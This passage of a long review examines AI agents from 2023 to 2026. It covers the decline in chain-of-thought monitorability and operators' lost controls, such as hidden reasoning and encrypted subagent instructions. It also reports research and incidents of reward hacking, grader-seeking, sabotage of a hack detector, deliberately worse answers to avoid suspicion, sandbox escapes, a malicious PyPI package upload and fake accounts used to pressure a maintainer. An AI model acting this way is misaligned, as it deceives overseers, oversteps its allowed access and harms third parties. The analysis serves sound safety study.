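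Researchers disagree about what else caused the decline. OpenAI researchers attribute it to a jump in intelligence. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that the decline is too large to fit the earlier trend and is concentrated in tests where candid reasoning would look bad. OpenAI's comparison of equal-length traces answers part of that objection, since shorter traces explain several of the gaps, but it does not explain why the traces got shorter.

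OpenAI's later study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), supports a mixture of causes. It reports that better text prediction and some architecture changes help models reason without a written trace, while reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase their control over the trace. These are indirect signs of monitorability, so they don't contradict the steady scores of December 2025. But they make it risky to assume that the same training will stay harmless at a larger scale, and OpenAI expects traces to become harder to monitor as models improve. AISI had warned of this decline in May 2026, based on 25 expert interviews. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that support monitoring were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

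Developers may be able to reverse part of this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a trace for being informative about the model's own output. The reward doesn't use a monitor, so the model isn't trained against one. This extra stage improved monitorability in three models whose traces the researchers had deliberately degraded. It is unknown whether it would restore what Astra lost, because a model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may give an informative account without depending on it.

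### What is left of the 2023 premises

In long and difficult work, an agent's written plans still cause its actions, because the model has to use the text it writes, and a monitor can usually learn a good deal from that text. This is not true of quick choices, and the range of choices that count as quick is growing. The stronger claim, that the reasoning includes everything that influenced the agent, was doubtful in 2023 and is false of current models.

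Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also assumed that the model wouldn't know it was running an agent. Training on agentic tasks has made that assumption false, as Kirk-Giannini's critics predicted, and models now mention their graders in their written reasoning. The premise that anything carried between steps passes through readable memory holds best where a scaffold still passes information along, such as in a memory file or an instruction to a subagent. Within a single run, more of what is carried between steps is hidden, and some providers withhold the reasoning trace itself from outside users.

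Reading an agent's reasoning has therefore become a way to catch some misconduct, but it is much less reliable for ruling misconduct out. For example, a monitor might review 1,000 runs, 100 of them dishonest, and pass 95 percent of the honest ones. If it catches 80 of the dishonest runs, about 2.3 percent of the runs it passes are dishonest. If less informative traces mean it catches only 40, that share rises to 6.6 percent. An incriminating sentence is worth acting on in both cases, but a clean trace is less reassuring in the second.

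## 2023 to 2026: what operators can still inspect, change and stop

An *operator* is an organisation or person that runs an agent on a model trained by someone else. Most organisations that run agents are operators. The company that trains a model can read its full reasoning traces, while operators can usually change the agent's prompts, tools and permissions, but not the model's weights. In 2023 operators controlled most of what made the system an agent, because planning and memory were in prompts and ordinary code. Part of that control has since passed to the companies that train the models.

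### The safeguards of December 2023

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a December 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, lists ways to keep agents safe and accountable. Operators should test the agent on its intended task, require a person's approval for important actions, block some actions entirely, and make the agent pause periodically until someone renews its authorisation. They should show users the agent's reasoning and a ledger of its actions, and could have a second AI system monitor both. Users should always be able to shut down the agent and any subagents it has started.

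Operators could also edit the agent's goal, task list and memory directly. The table shows how the main controls have changed.

| Control | Position in late 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the goal | Unchanged | The goal is still text in the prompt, though the model may not follow it. |
| Reading and editing the plan | Weakened, and lost where the provider withholds reasoning | Much of the planning happens in the reasoning trace. |
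| Editing memory | Unchanged for files, lost for encrypted histories | Some providers return compacted histories in unreadable form. |
| Swapping a component | Weakened | The same weights plan and choose tools. |
| Approving steps | Available, but harder to use well | Agents take far more steps. |
| Limiting the loop | Weakened for subagents | Some services set no limit on their total number. |
| Keeping logs | Weakened | Actions stay visible, but some instructions between agents do not. |
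| Cutting access | Stronger | Operators have better isolation tools, though models are also better at escaping. |

### Plans that operators cannot read

A BabyAGI user could open the task list, delete a bad task and let the program continue. A reasoning model does much of its planning in its reasoning trace, and OpenAI's API does not return the text of that trace. Operators can see how many tokens the reasoning used, and they pay for those tokens. They can also choose how much the model reasons, up to "max", and cap the total number of tokens. If the model reaches the cap while it is still reasoning, the operator pays for the reasoning but receives no answer.

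By default, the GPT-5.6 models reuse hidden reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation. An operator can turn this off, which drops all the earlier reasoning, but can't find one mistaken assumption and remove only that.

OpenAI chooses to withhold the full reasoning of some models. Training doesn't require this, and the company's open model gpt-oss provides its full reasoning, as a user notes in the forum thread *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*. An operator can also have any agent write a plan to a file and wait for approval. But the model may not follow the approved plan unless the operator also writes a program that gives the model one task at a time, as BabyAGI did.

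Withheld reasoning also makes automatic monitoring less effective, since monitors do much better when they can read the trace. When a provider withholds the trace, only the provider can run a monitor that reads it. Shavit and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that even this kind of monitor has a weakness, because a malicious instruction that takes over the agent may also take over a monitor that reads the same text.

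### Compacted histories

When an agent keeps its memory in files, as with Anthropic's memory tool, an operator can still correct it by editing a line. Operators often can't edit compacted histories this way. According to OpenAI documentation quoted in the forum thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, compaction keeps the user's messages word for word but replaces the assistant's messages, tool calls, tool results and reasoning with a single encrypted item. OpenAI tells developers to pass the compacted history on unchanged. xAI's *Advanced API Usage* describes a form of compaction that also returns an encrypted item developers must not modify.

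Suppose an agent misreads a test result early in a long session. Before compaction, the operator can find the result in the history and point out the mistake. After compaction, the operator can't see whether the mistake survived, but can still add a message with the correct result or restart from its own copy of the original messages, if it kept one. The operator can avoid the problem by having its scaffold write a readable summary instead, but may then lose some of the benefit of a model's training in compaction.

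### Instructions between agents

OpenAI also offers a beta service in which a root agent starts and coordinates subagents on OpenAI's side rather than in the operator's program. The operator can still influence this coordination through the prompt, for example by telling the model to delegate only when the user asks. Every subagent has access to the same tools as the root, so an operator can't limit a research subagent to the search tool through configuration alone.

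Since early June 2026, OpenAI's Codex has encrypted the instructions that a main agent gives its subagents, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents*. The session history shows an unreadable string where the task description used to be. *Multi-Agent Auditability Gap* (2026) reports that the description is also missing from the tool for listing active agents, and that an update on 14 July made the encryption unavoidable for GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra. Luna, the smallest model in that family, still used readable instructions when The Decoder reported on the change.

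OpenAI had not explained the encryption. It may want to stop competitors from training on the instructions, or to pass them between requests without storing readable text on its servers. According to OpenAI's technical reference, messages between agents can be either readable or encrypted, so the service can work without hiding them.

The logs still record the commands agents run and the files they change. If a subagent deletes a test, an operator can see the deletion but may be unable to tell whether the main agent ordered it. In 2023, Shavit and colleagues suggested showing users an agent's exchanges with other agents, partly so users could notice if one of those agents was trying to manipulate it.

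### Replacing one part of an agent

Operators of early scaffolds could test and replace parts separately. Shavit and colleagues describe a company that used GPT-4 to build an agent for troubleshooting cloud services, and tested its information gathering, calculation and reasoning separately. If one part performed badly, the company could change that part's prompt or use another model for it.

An agent like deep research uses the same weights to plan, search and judge results, so an operator can't replace the planning alone. The operator can replace the whole model, which de Macedo counts as one of a scaffold's means of control. But OpenAI's hidden reasoning carries over only within one family of models, so an operator who switches from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 during a task loses it. Another company's model can't decrypt OpenAI's compacted histories either. Tools, files and databases remain as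 easy to replace as before.

### Approvals and limits on the loop

A program can still hold an action until a person approves it. Shavit and colleagues warned that the person may lack the context to understand the action, or may approve actions without thinking when there are many to approve quickly. Kimi K2.6's swarm can take 4,000 coordinated steps, and approving them all at ten seconds each would take about 11 hours. Operators therefore have to reserve approval for a few kinds of action, such as payments and deletions. Shavit and colleagues advised making actions easier to undo if people review them only afterwards.

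This selection is harder when an agent uses a mouse, because the program would have to work out what the agent is about to click before deciding whether to ask.

Operators' limits on the loop have also changed. AutoGPT's user could cap the number of steps it took unattended. OpenAI's hosted subagent service lets operators set how many subagents run at once, with a default of three, but sets no fixed limit on the total number or on how deeply they can be nested. A long run can therefore use hundreds of subagents even if only three run at a time.

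Operators still have one strong way to stop an agent, which is to withhold the results of tools they provide. When an agent calls one of these tools, it has to wait for the operator's program to return the result. This may not stop a subagent that needs only tools hosted by OpenAI, such as web search.

### A check in code and a habit in the weights

Ye and colleagues' spreadsheet experiment shows what can change when training replaces a rule in the scaffold. Many of their tasks include a few example cells in the range that the agent has to fill in, and agents often overwrote them. The specialized scaffold ran a check whenever the agent tried to finish:

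1. The program opens the original workbook and the agent's version.
2. It compares the cells in the answer range that already contained fixed values.
3. If any have changed, it rejects the attempt to finish and tells the agent to restore them.

As long as the code works correctly, the agent can't submit a workbook with a changed example, whatever the model outputs. This guarantee is narrow. The check doesn't cover formulas or cells outside the range, and the agent may run out of turns before it produces an acceptable workbook.

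Without the code, the trained model protected the examples in 24 of 26 selected test tasks, or 92 percent. It has a *tendency* to follow the rule, and even a strong tendency produces failures if an agent does enough tasks. If the model follows a rule with probability *p* on each task, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in *n* tasks is

`1 − pⁿ`

With *p* at 24/26, this probability is 55 percent for 10 tasks and 98 percent for 50. The real risk on ordinary spreadsheets is probably lower, because Ye and colleagues chose those 26 tasks from cases where the untrained model needed help. The check's protection, by contrast, does not weaken as the number of tasks grows.

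A learned habit is also harder to remove. With the scaffold, an operator who wanted an agent to replace the examples could disable the check by changing one entry in the file that listed active components. With the trained model, the operator has to tell the model to act against its habit, which may not work. But a habit may cover cases that the check's author did not think of, such as formulas. An operator can have both benefits by using the trained model and keeping the check.

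### How well instructions still work

Operators can easily change an instruction in a prompt, as they can code, but its effect depends on the model. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex, without retraining the models. In Srinivasan's teams of Claude agents, instructions that combined a safety document with a named safety lead also restored safe behaviour.

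Operators who use the models in their own scaffolds would need to add similar instructions themselves. A program can offer further protection by checking an agent's claims. De Macedo recommends comparing them with the actual state of the agent's environment. For example, a program could look for the missing file itself and add the result to the agent's report.

In a more serious case in July 2026, the UK's AISI ran a cybersecurity test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted.

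AISI then replayed the scenario (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, October 2026). Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Yet when asked about such an attack separately, the model often said it would be harmful. The model could therefore judge an attack correctly when asked and still not act on that judgment during the task.

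This result shows that an operator can't rely on a model to draw the obvious conclusion from a warning, especially after someone has removed its other safeguards. A clear prohibition might have worked, since the added sentence stated a fact but did not forbid the attack.

### Permissions and sandboxes

One could reply that operators have lost little that reliably protected them. Readable goals and plans helped people notice problems, but they did not stop an agent from acting. The limits that could stop it, such as AutoGPT's restriction to one folder, were outside the model in 2023, and such limits still are. Shaket (2026) argues for this division in *Agent harness engineering*, with capabilities moving into the model while permissions, sandboxing and policy stay in the infrastructure. AISI's test supports the point, because blocking the agent's access to the public internet would have prevented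 the attack on the project, however the model interpreted the warning.

Operators can now enforce these limits more strictly. Red Hat's *Beyond container boundaries* argues that a model can reason its way around its built-in safeguards, and that containers alone are not enough to hold an agent with access to files, a network and a command line. It recommends limits enforced by the *kernel*, the central part of an operating system, which programs have to go through to open a file or a network connection. If the kernel blocks access to a file, a prompt cannot override it. The article describes how OpenShell, an open-source sandbox started by NVIDIA, restricts which files an agent can reach, which requests its programs can make to the kernel and which network connections each program can open. Red Hat sells a product that includes OpenShell, so it has a commercial interest in this argument.

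The most obvious limit of the reply is that sandboxes can fail. According to Shaket, the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 first escaped from the sandbox where they were being tested. Shavit and colleagues had warned in 2023 that existing sandboxes might not hold highly capable agents. Better isolation doesn't necessarily make operators safer than they were in 2023, because the agents it has to contain are also more capable.

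An agent can also do harm through permitted actions. Shavit and colleagues give the example of an agent that may send email and could use it to persuade someone to take an action the agent itself is forbidden to take. A program that checks only whether the agent may send email would let the message through. Narrower permissions reduce this risk, but they also prevent some useful work, such as web research, which requires network access.

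Permissions determine which actions an agent can take, but not whether a permitted action serves the user's purpose. A readable plan used to help operators judge that. Someone who could read the agent's reasons might have caught the email before the agent sent it. If the trace is withheld, the operator has to judge from the email alone.

Operators also have to set up these protections correctly. Anthropic lets customers run an agent's commands on their own computers. Red Hat notes that the customer is then responsible for isolating the agent, enforcing policy and protecting passwords and access tokens. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* describes a service in which OpenAI runs the Codex scaffold and sends tool calls to a sandbox, which the operator can host. An operator who hosts the sandbox controls the machine that runs the commands, but OpenAI controls both the loop and the model.

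### Who can fix a fault

Shavit and colleagues illustrate shared responsibility with an imaginary assistant. A user outside Japan asks it to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have trained a more reliable model, the operator could have required approval for purchases, the user could have kept control of the money, and the airline could have asked for a person's consent.

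With a 2023 scaffold, the operator could often also repair the cause. The operator could change the scoring formula if the program had failed to retrieve a note about the user's location, or rewrite the planning prompt if it encouraged needless travel. When the cause is a decision that the model learned in training, the operator can add an instruction, put a check around the action or choose another model, but only someone who can change the weights can remove the cause.

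For closed models, usually only the developer can change trained behavior. AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less often in its replayed scenario, an improvement that operators could not have made themselves. Statements about being tested also appeared more often in the newer models' output, so part of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

Operators of open models can retrain them. Ye and colleagues trained their 9-billion-parameter student model for spreadsheets on 487 recorded sessions, a number many companies could collect. But retraining is less precise than editing a line of code. When they repeated the training with the same data and different random seeds, the success rates on the test tasks were 43, 44 and 49 percent. An operator who retrains a model to fix one fault has to test the rest of its behaviour again.

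Encryption can prevent an operator from even diagnosing a fault. The Decoder reports that some Codex subagents failed because the system could not decrypt their instructions. The affected developers could not read the instructions or repair the handover, and a bug report included a request for OpenAI to keep a readable copy on the user's computer.

### What the law expects of deployers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses the term *deployer* for an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. For uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as selecting job applicants, Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign trained people with the authority to oversee the system. Deployers must also monitor the system and, if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. These duties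 were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring.

Most ordinary coding and research agents fall outside the high-risk class, but other law still applies to them. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

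The AI Act also affects operators who try to repair a model themselves. Under Article 25, a deployer that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system takes on the much heavier duties of a provider. Retraining an open model to correct a fault could count as such a modification, but a deployer that does not change the weights has to rely on the provider to fix the fault.

Article 26 also requires deployers to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, but only if the logs are under their control. A company whose hiring agent uses encrypted delegation could keep every log it receives and still be unable to show what one agent told another to look for in applicants.

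## 2025 to 2026: whether agentic training produces goals of the kind classic theory feared

Operators who can't retrain a model depend on whatever tendencies its training left in the weights. In 2023, Cotton-Barratt warned that selection by training, unlike imitation or a scaffold, might leave a model with goals that nobody chose. Companies then trained models on whether whole attempts at agentic tasks succeeded. By the end of 2026, researchers had evidence about the effects of this training from partly trained models, tests of released models and break-ins at real organisations.

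### The classic argument as four claims

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what training makes a system good at from what the system itself pursues. People design a bottle cap to keep water in, for example, but the cap pursues nothing. The paper defines an *optimizer* as a system that searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective stored inside it. If training produces a model like this, the *base objective* is the one training uses to score the model, and the *mesa-objective* is the one the model uses to pick its actions. Developers write the base objective but do not choose the mesa-objective, which results from training.

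Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, applied similar reasoning to a concrete plan, which was to train one powerful network on a wide variety of difficult tasks using human feedback. The argument in these two works depends on four claims, any of which could be false while the others are true:

1. Training on success across varied tasks favours models that search for ways to bring about outcomes.
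2. The outcome a model comes to pursue differs from the one its developers specified.
3. The model keeps pursuing that outcome in situations unlike those in training.
4. A capable model that understands its position hides its goal for as long as people could correct it.

The second claim covers goal misgeneralization, as when an agent kept collecting keys it had no use for. Training scores only behaviour, so goals that lead to the same actions get the same score.

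A model with some other goal would conceal it if the model learned what training rewards and complied to serve that goal. Hubinger and colleagues call this *deceptive alignment*. Cotra adds that human graders make mistakes, so a model that works out what they will reward can earn more reward than an honest one. If it ever became able to control its own rewards, doing so would maximise reward and also serve almost any other ambitious goal, so the danger doesn't depend on which goal training produced.

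### Why agentic training fits the theory better than scaffolds did

Hubinger and colleagues explain the pull towards learned search with a small model. Training can supply a total amount of optimization P, measured in bits, where each bit halves the set of candidate behaviours. There are N situations, each needing its own behaviour. The model can do an amount of search x for itself when it meets a situation, and giving it that ability uses up f(x) of the training. Each situation then receives

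`(P − f(x)) / N + x`

Training has to spread its effort over all N situations, while the model can direct its whole search at the one in front of it. Suppose P is 1,000 and f(x) is 10x², a cost invented for this example. The best choice of x then changes as follows:

| Situations (N) | Best amount of search by the model (x) | Total per situation | Share from the model's own search |
|---|---|---|---|
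| 20 | 1 | 50.5 | 2% |
| 100 | 5 | 12.5 | 40% |
| 200 | 10 | 10 | 100% |

Agentic training has moved toward the conditions that Hubinger and colleagues thought would make learned search more likely. They thought narrow tasks would make it less likely, and developers now train general agents on thousands of simulated tools and applications. They also expected a hand-built search program to reduce a model's need to search, and reasoning training has replaced much of what Tree of Thoughts, one such program, did. They thought the ability to save intermediate results would favour learned search, and models now write long reasoning traces and keep notes. In the scaffolds of 2023, by contrast, no training signal reached the planning loop, so success at the task could not shape the loop's goals.

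Skill at planning does not establish the other three claims. R1 looks for a solution to whatever problem the user supplies, so its objective is in the prompt and changes with it. If reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities the base model already had, better planning is even weaker evidence that training built a new goal. Hubinger and colleagues assumed that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, but said it was unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

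### How fully models pursue the goals they receive

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues, 2025) measures how much of its ability a model uses when given a goal. The tasks involve gathering information, thinking hard and carrying out a plan, such as measuring blocks with a noisy instrument and building a tower from them. The researchers tested the component skills separately, estimated how well a model with those skills could do on the whole task, and compared this with its actual performance. A model that knows how to average several measurements but takes only one before building is less goal-directed than it could be.

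Most of the tested models, which came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, performed below what their abilities allowed, and prompts urging them to try harder made only a moderate difference. This result fits poorly with the idea of a relentless optimizer, but those models had less agentic training than the agents of 2026. The test also covers only goals that a user assigns, so a low score could mean either that a model lacks drive or that training has given it some other aim.

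### Whether training teaches a model to satisfy its grader

The *grader* is the automated process that scores a model's attempts in training. A model *reward hacks* when it gets a high score without doing the job, for instance by altering the tests that its code has to pass. Such a model may have learned a few tricks, or a more general tendency to work out what the grader rewards and produce it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the general tendency *reward-seeking*. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeker behaves the same as a model that follows its developers' intentions whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended.

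Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model believes about its grader:

1. They took saved copies, or checkpoints, from early and late in o3's reinforcement learning. This training run was for capabilities and included no safety training.
2. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership values honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed.
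3. They gave both copies coding tasks that a model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.
4. They compared how often the two copies broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

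The researchers put the beliefs in documents because a model might disbelieve a strange claim in its prompt or recognise it as a test. They also ran a control on 14 coding evaluations, using harmless style choices such as which quotation marks to use. Sensitivity to the grader's preferences tended to rise over the training run, while sensitivity to differences between other authorities, such as users and company leaders, changed comparatively little. Both should have risen if later checkpoints had merely absorbed documents better.

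This is good evidence that capabilities training can make a model follow its grader against its developers' wishes. In one transcript, a user asked for an odd number, but stray data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the late checkpoint explicitly disregarded the user's request. The researchers chose such transcripts for their clarity. Across their targeted tests, two checkpoints wrote about graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts and acted to satisfy them in 39 to 42 percent.

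The result comes from checkpoints that had no safety training, and the strength of the trend varied between tasks. It also doesn't show whether a model treats the grader's approval as an end or as a means to something else, which matters a great deal to the classic argument. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable answers, and did not find the same effect. That was a course project on one model, so it can't identify which difference in training was responsible.

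### How cheating in training spreads to other behaviour

Learning to cheat could matter more if it changed how a model behaves elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested whether it does. They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning in real coding environments that Anthropic knew could be exploited. One trick was to make a program exit early with a code that the test software treated as success.

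As the model learned to cheat, tests showed that it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. In about half its answers to simple questions about its goals, it reasoned about how to appear aligned. When the researchers had it work on their own project's code, in about 12 percent of attempts it tried to sabotage a tool for detecting reward hacking. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in chat, but much of the misbehaviour remained in agentic tasks.

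The most informative result came from telling the model in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The reward and the rewarded actions were much the same, so the difference must have come largely from what the cheating meant in context. This technique, called *inoculation prompting*, is only a partial remedy, and Højmark and colleagues cite later work in which it still led to undesirable generalization.

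MacDiarmid and colleagues had set up the training so that the model would find the cheats, so their result is evidence about what follows from cheating, not how often it arises unaided. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that another Anthropic study, from August 2026, also found more serious misbehaviour in models that had learned to cheat in training. Højmark and colleagues' tests of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with open weights, link the two kinds of evidence. In a version that other researchers had trained to cheat, beliefs about the grader shifted behaviour by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model.

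Agentic training can make a model less safe even when the model doesn't cheat during training. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned safety-trained models on harmless agentic tasks and found that they became more likely to carry out harmful requests and less likely to refuse them. They then started each response with a short generated sentence that steered the model towards refusing such requests, which restored much of the caution without hurting performance on ordinary tasks. The side effect looks more like a weakened habit of refusal than a new goal, because one added sentence can largely correct it.

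### Cheating rates in released models

Developers try to train these tendencies out before release, with very uneven results. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. One agent, asked to free up space in shared storage, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it.

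OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent, while Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. The strongest models had the lowest rates, which suggests that training capable agents does not automatically lead to cheating.

UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, had reported a compatible result in July. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in every one of its capability evaluations. CyberScoop adds that a model's tendency to cheat was unrelated to its capability, and that the researchers blame training and alignment methods. When a user challenged them, models called the rule-breaking wrong less than half the time.

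Højmark and colleagues point out, however, that a reward-seeker should do well on alignment tests, because it gives evaluators what they want. When the researchers gave GPT-5.5 a choice between a grader's coding style and a user's, it treated the choice as a test and followed the user. Gray Swan's figures therefore show that developers can greatly reduce visible cheating, but not whether a model with a low cheating rate has stopped trying to work out what its graders want or has become better at it.

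### Whether a goal lasts

A goal of the kind classic theory feared should survive long tasks and changes of setting. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested the simplest version of this in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*. They gave agents a goal at the start of a simulated trading job, then exposed them to competing pressures over a long run. All the models drifted to some degree, though the best, a scaffolded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to repeat patterns already in the context, so an agent's recent actions gradually competed with its instructions.

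Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at the errors themselves. If a model makes the same mistake every time, it may be pursuing the wrong objective. If its mistakes scatter in all directions, it is merely unreliable. They separate the two with a standard statistical division of error into bias, the consistent part, and variance, the part that changes from run to run:

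`incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)`

Incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance rather than bias, so a squared bias of 0.03 and a variance of 0.09 give an incoherence of 75 percent. The researchers found that errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models were more coherent than small ones on easy tasks, but on hard tasks they were often no more coherent, and sometimes less. The researchers concluded that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

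This counts against the persistence claim for the errors measured, but it is easy to read too much into it. Incoherence is a proportion, so it can rise while consistent errors stay just as common. Some of the damage in the classic argument would also come from actions that succeed, which an analysis of mistakes leaves out. The late o3 checkpoint did not break its promises at random, since one change of belief moved its rate from 9 to 87 percent.

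### Four break-ins by agents working on a test

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had entered real computer systems. All began as capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent retrieves a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. The incidents involved seven runs, which lasted about 10 to 34 hours each. Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for other incidents and found none of similar severity.

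Claude Mythos 5 produced the worst case. It read that a simulated employee would sometimes install a software package that did not yet exist, and set out to publish a malicious package of that name on PyPI, the real public repository for Python software. Over about 1,900 actions, it tried many email providers, looked for a phone number it could use to register, and briefly looked for cryptocurrency to pay for one. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies scanning for threats. One of the systems leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database.

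Throughout, Mythos 5 mostly wrote that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic took such statements largely at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By the end of August, when it published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic had identified motivated reasoning and harmful pursuit of a narrow task as alignment problems.

The September assessment shows why. When researchers gave fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence in isolation, the copies judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real in only about 1 percent of cases. The researchers then restarted the transcript at various points with small changes:

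| Change | What happened |
|---|---|
| Stronger signs that the system was real, just before the model committed to its plan | Statements that it might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but actions outside the exercise stayed at about 45 percent |
| A line stating outright that the host was on the public internet | No uploads by the original route, though 22 percent of runs looked for a simulated one |
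| A reminder of which systems were in scope, immediately before the next action | 90 percent of runs stopped |
| The same reminder, three turns earlier | 40 percent stopped |
| No reminder | None stopped |

*From Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.*

The model stopped after a one-line reminder, which suggests that it had no settled aim of breaking into systems. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination with other agents and no attempt to hide the evidence. But after only three turns, the model put the task ahead of a recent instruction. This persistence differs from the kind in the classic argument because the goal came from the prompt and lasted for one run. It can still do serious damage, and the search for money and phone numbers shows that an agent can start gathering resources to complete an ordinary assignment.

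Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was in scope because its name matched the fictional target's, and attacked it. Adding clues that nobody had authorised the attack made the model much less likely to continue. An internal research model stopped when it realised that its environment was real, but it carried on in most replays, so stopping may have been luck.

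Anthropic could not trace the biased reasoning to a single cause. It found examples in transcripts from reinforcement learning, but they did not become more common during training, which suggests that the reward did not directly encourage them. Adding more alignment exercises to the training reduced the problem. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while the later Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. The two later models did so only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

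Anthropic evaluated its own models here, partly using other Claude models as graders. It has signed an agreement giving METR wide access for an independent investigation.

### Concealed cheating and concealed goals

Models sometimes hide what they have done. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from the documentation of an Anthropic model, which gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its authority and deceived someone. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None involved effective steps to disable monitoring or erase records.

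Agents have also deceived outsiders to complete a task. In the UK AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5, the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the model's use of fake accounts as "a severe form of dishonesty".

In all of these cases, the behavior protects a particular cheat or serves a particular task. The classic claim is about a lasting goal that a model conceals across tasks, and there is no comparable example. Mythos 5 gave only a faint hint of tailoring its answers to an audience. When the researchers interrupted the transcript to ask about possible harm, the model acknowledged possible harm in 13 percent of its answers, and in 27 percent when they described the answer as a private note.

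The lack of examples offers limited reassurance, because a model that hid its goal successfully would leave none. Reassurance has to come from other evidence, such as evidence that models lack the skill to keep up a deception. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) relies partly on this kind of evidence. It argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It also acknowledges that covert capabilities might be stronger, and that models may recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

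METR reviewed that argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm had been low in July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. They relied only on the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication of their review, though it made no redactions.

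A safety case that depends on models' limited abilities weakens as models become more capable. If METR is right, what training does to a model's motives will matter more as this happens.

### Four accounts of what reinforcement learning leaves behind

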